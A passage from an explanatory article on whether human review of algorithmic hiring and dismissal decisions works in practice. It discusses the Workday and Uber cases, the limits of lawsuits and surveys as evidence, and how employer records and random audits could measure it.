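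The employers aren't defendants, so none has had to account for its recruiters' work in this case, as Uber had to for its risk team's. Workday can therefore rely on other companies' human review without showing how well any of those companies did it. If the case continues as a group claim about the software, the court may never examine the recruiters' work closely.

### Reviews that nobody hears about

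Lawsuits and fines can show that human review failed, or that a company couldn't prove it had taken place, but not how often it works. If the warehouse manager cancels a mistaken dismissal, the worker keeps his job and may never learn that the software had selected him. He has no reason to complain, so no court or regulator hears of it. A company sued once over a wrongful dismissal could have managers who stopped 200 others that year, or none.

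The cases also come from a narrow range of workplaces. Drivers and riders lose their accounts suddenly and by an automatic message, so they have strong reason to suspect that software made the decision. A worker dismissed in person by a manager who followed a score may have been treated no more carefully, but he would have less reason to ask whether software was involved.

Surveys don't fill the gap. Employees know when they have skipped a check, but not when they have done one and missed the error.

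Employers' records would be better evidence. The EU's and Colorado's rules will require employers to keep some records, but neither applies yet. Even with complete records, someone would have to judge which decisions were right. That is more practical for dismissals than for rejected applications. If a company's managers haven't overridden any recommendations in two years, a regulator or a union could pick fifty of those cases at random, talk to the workers and their shift leaders, and find out how many of the workers had been in the heavy bay.
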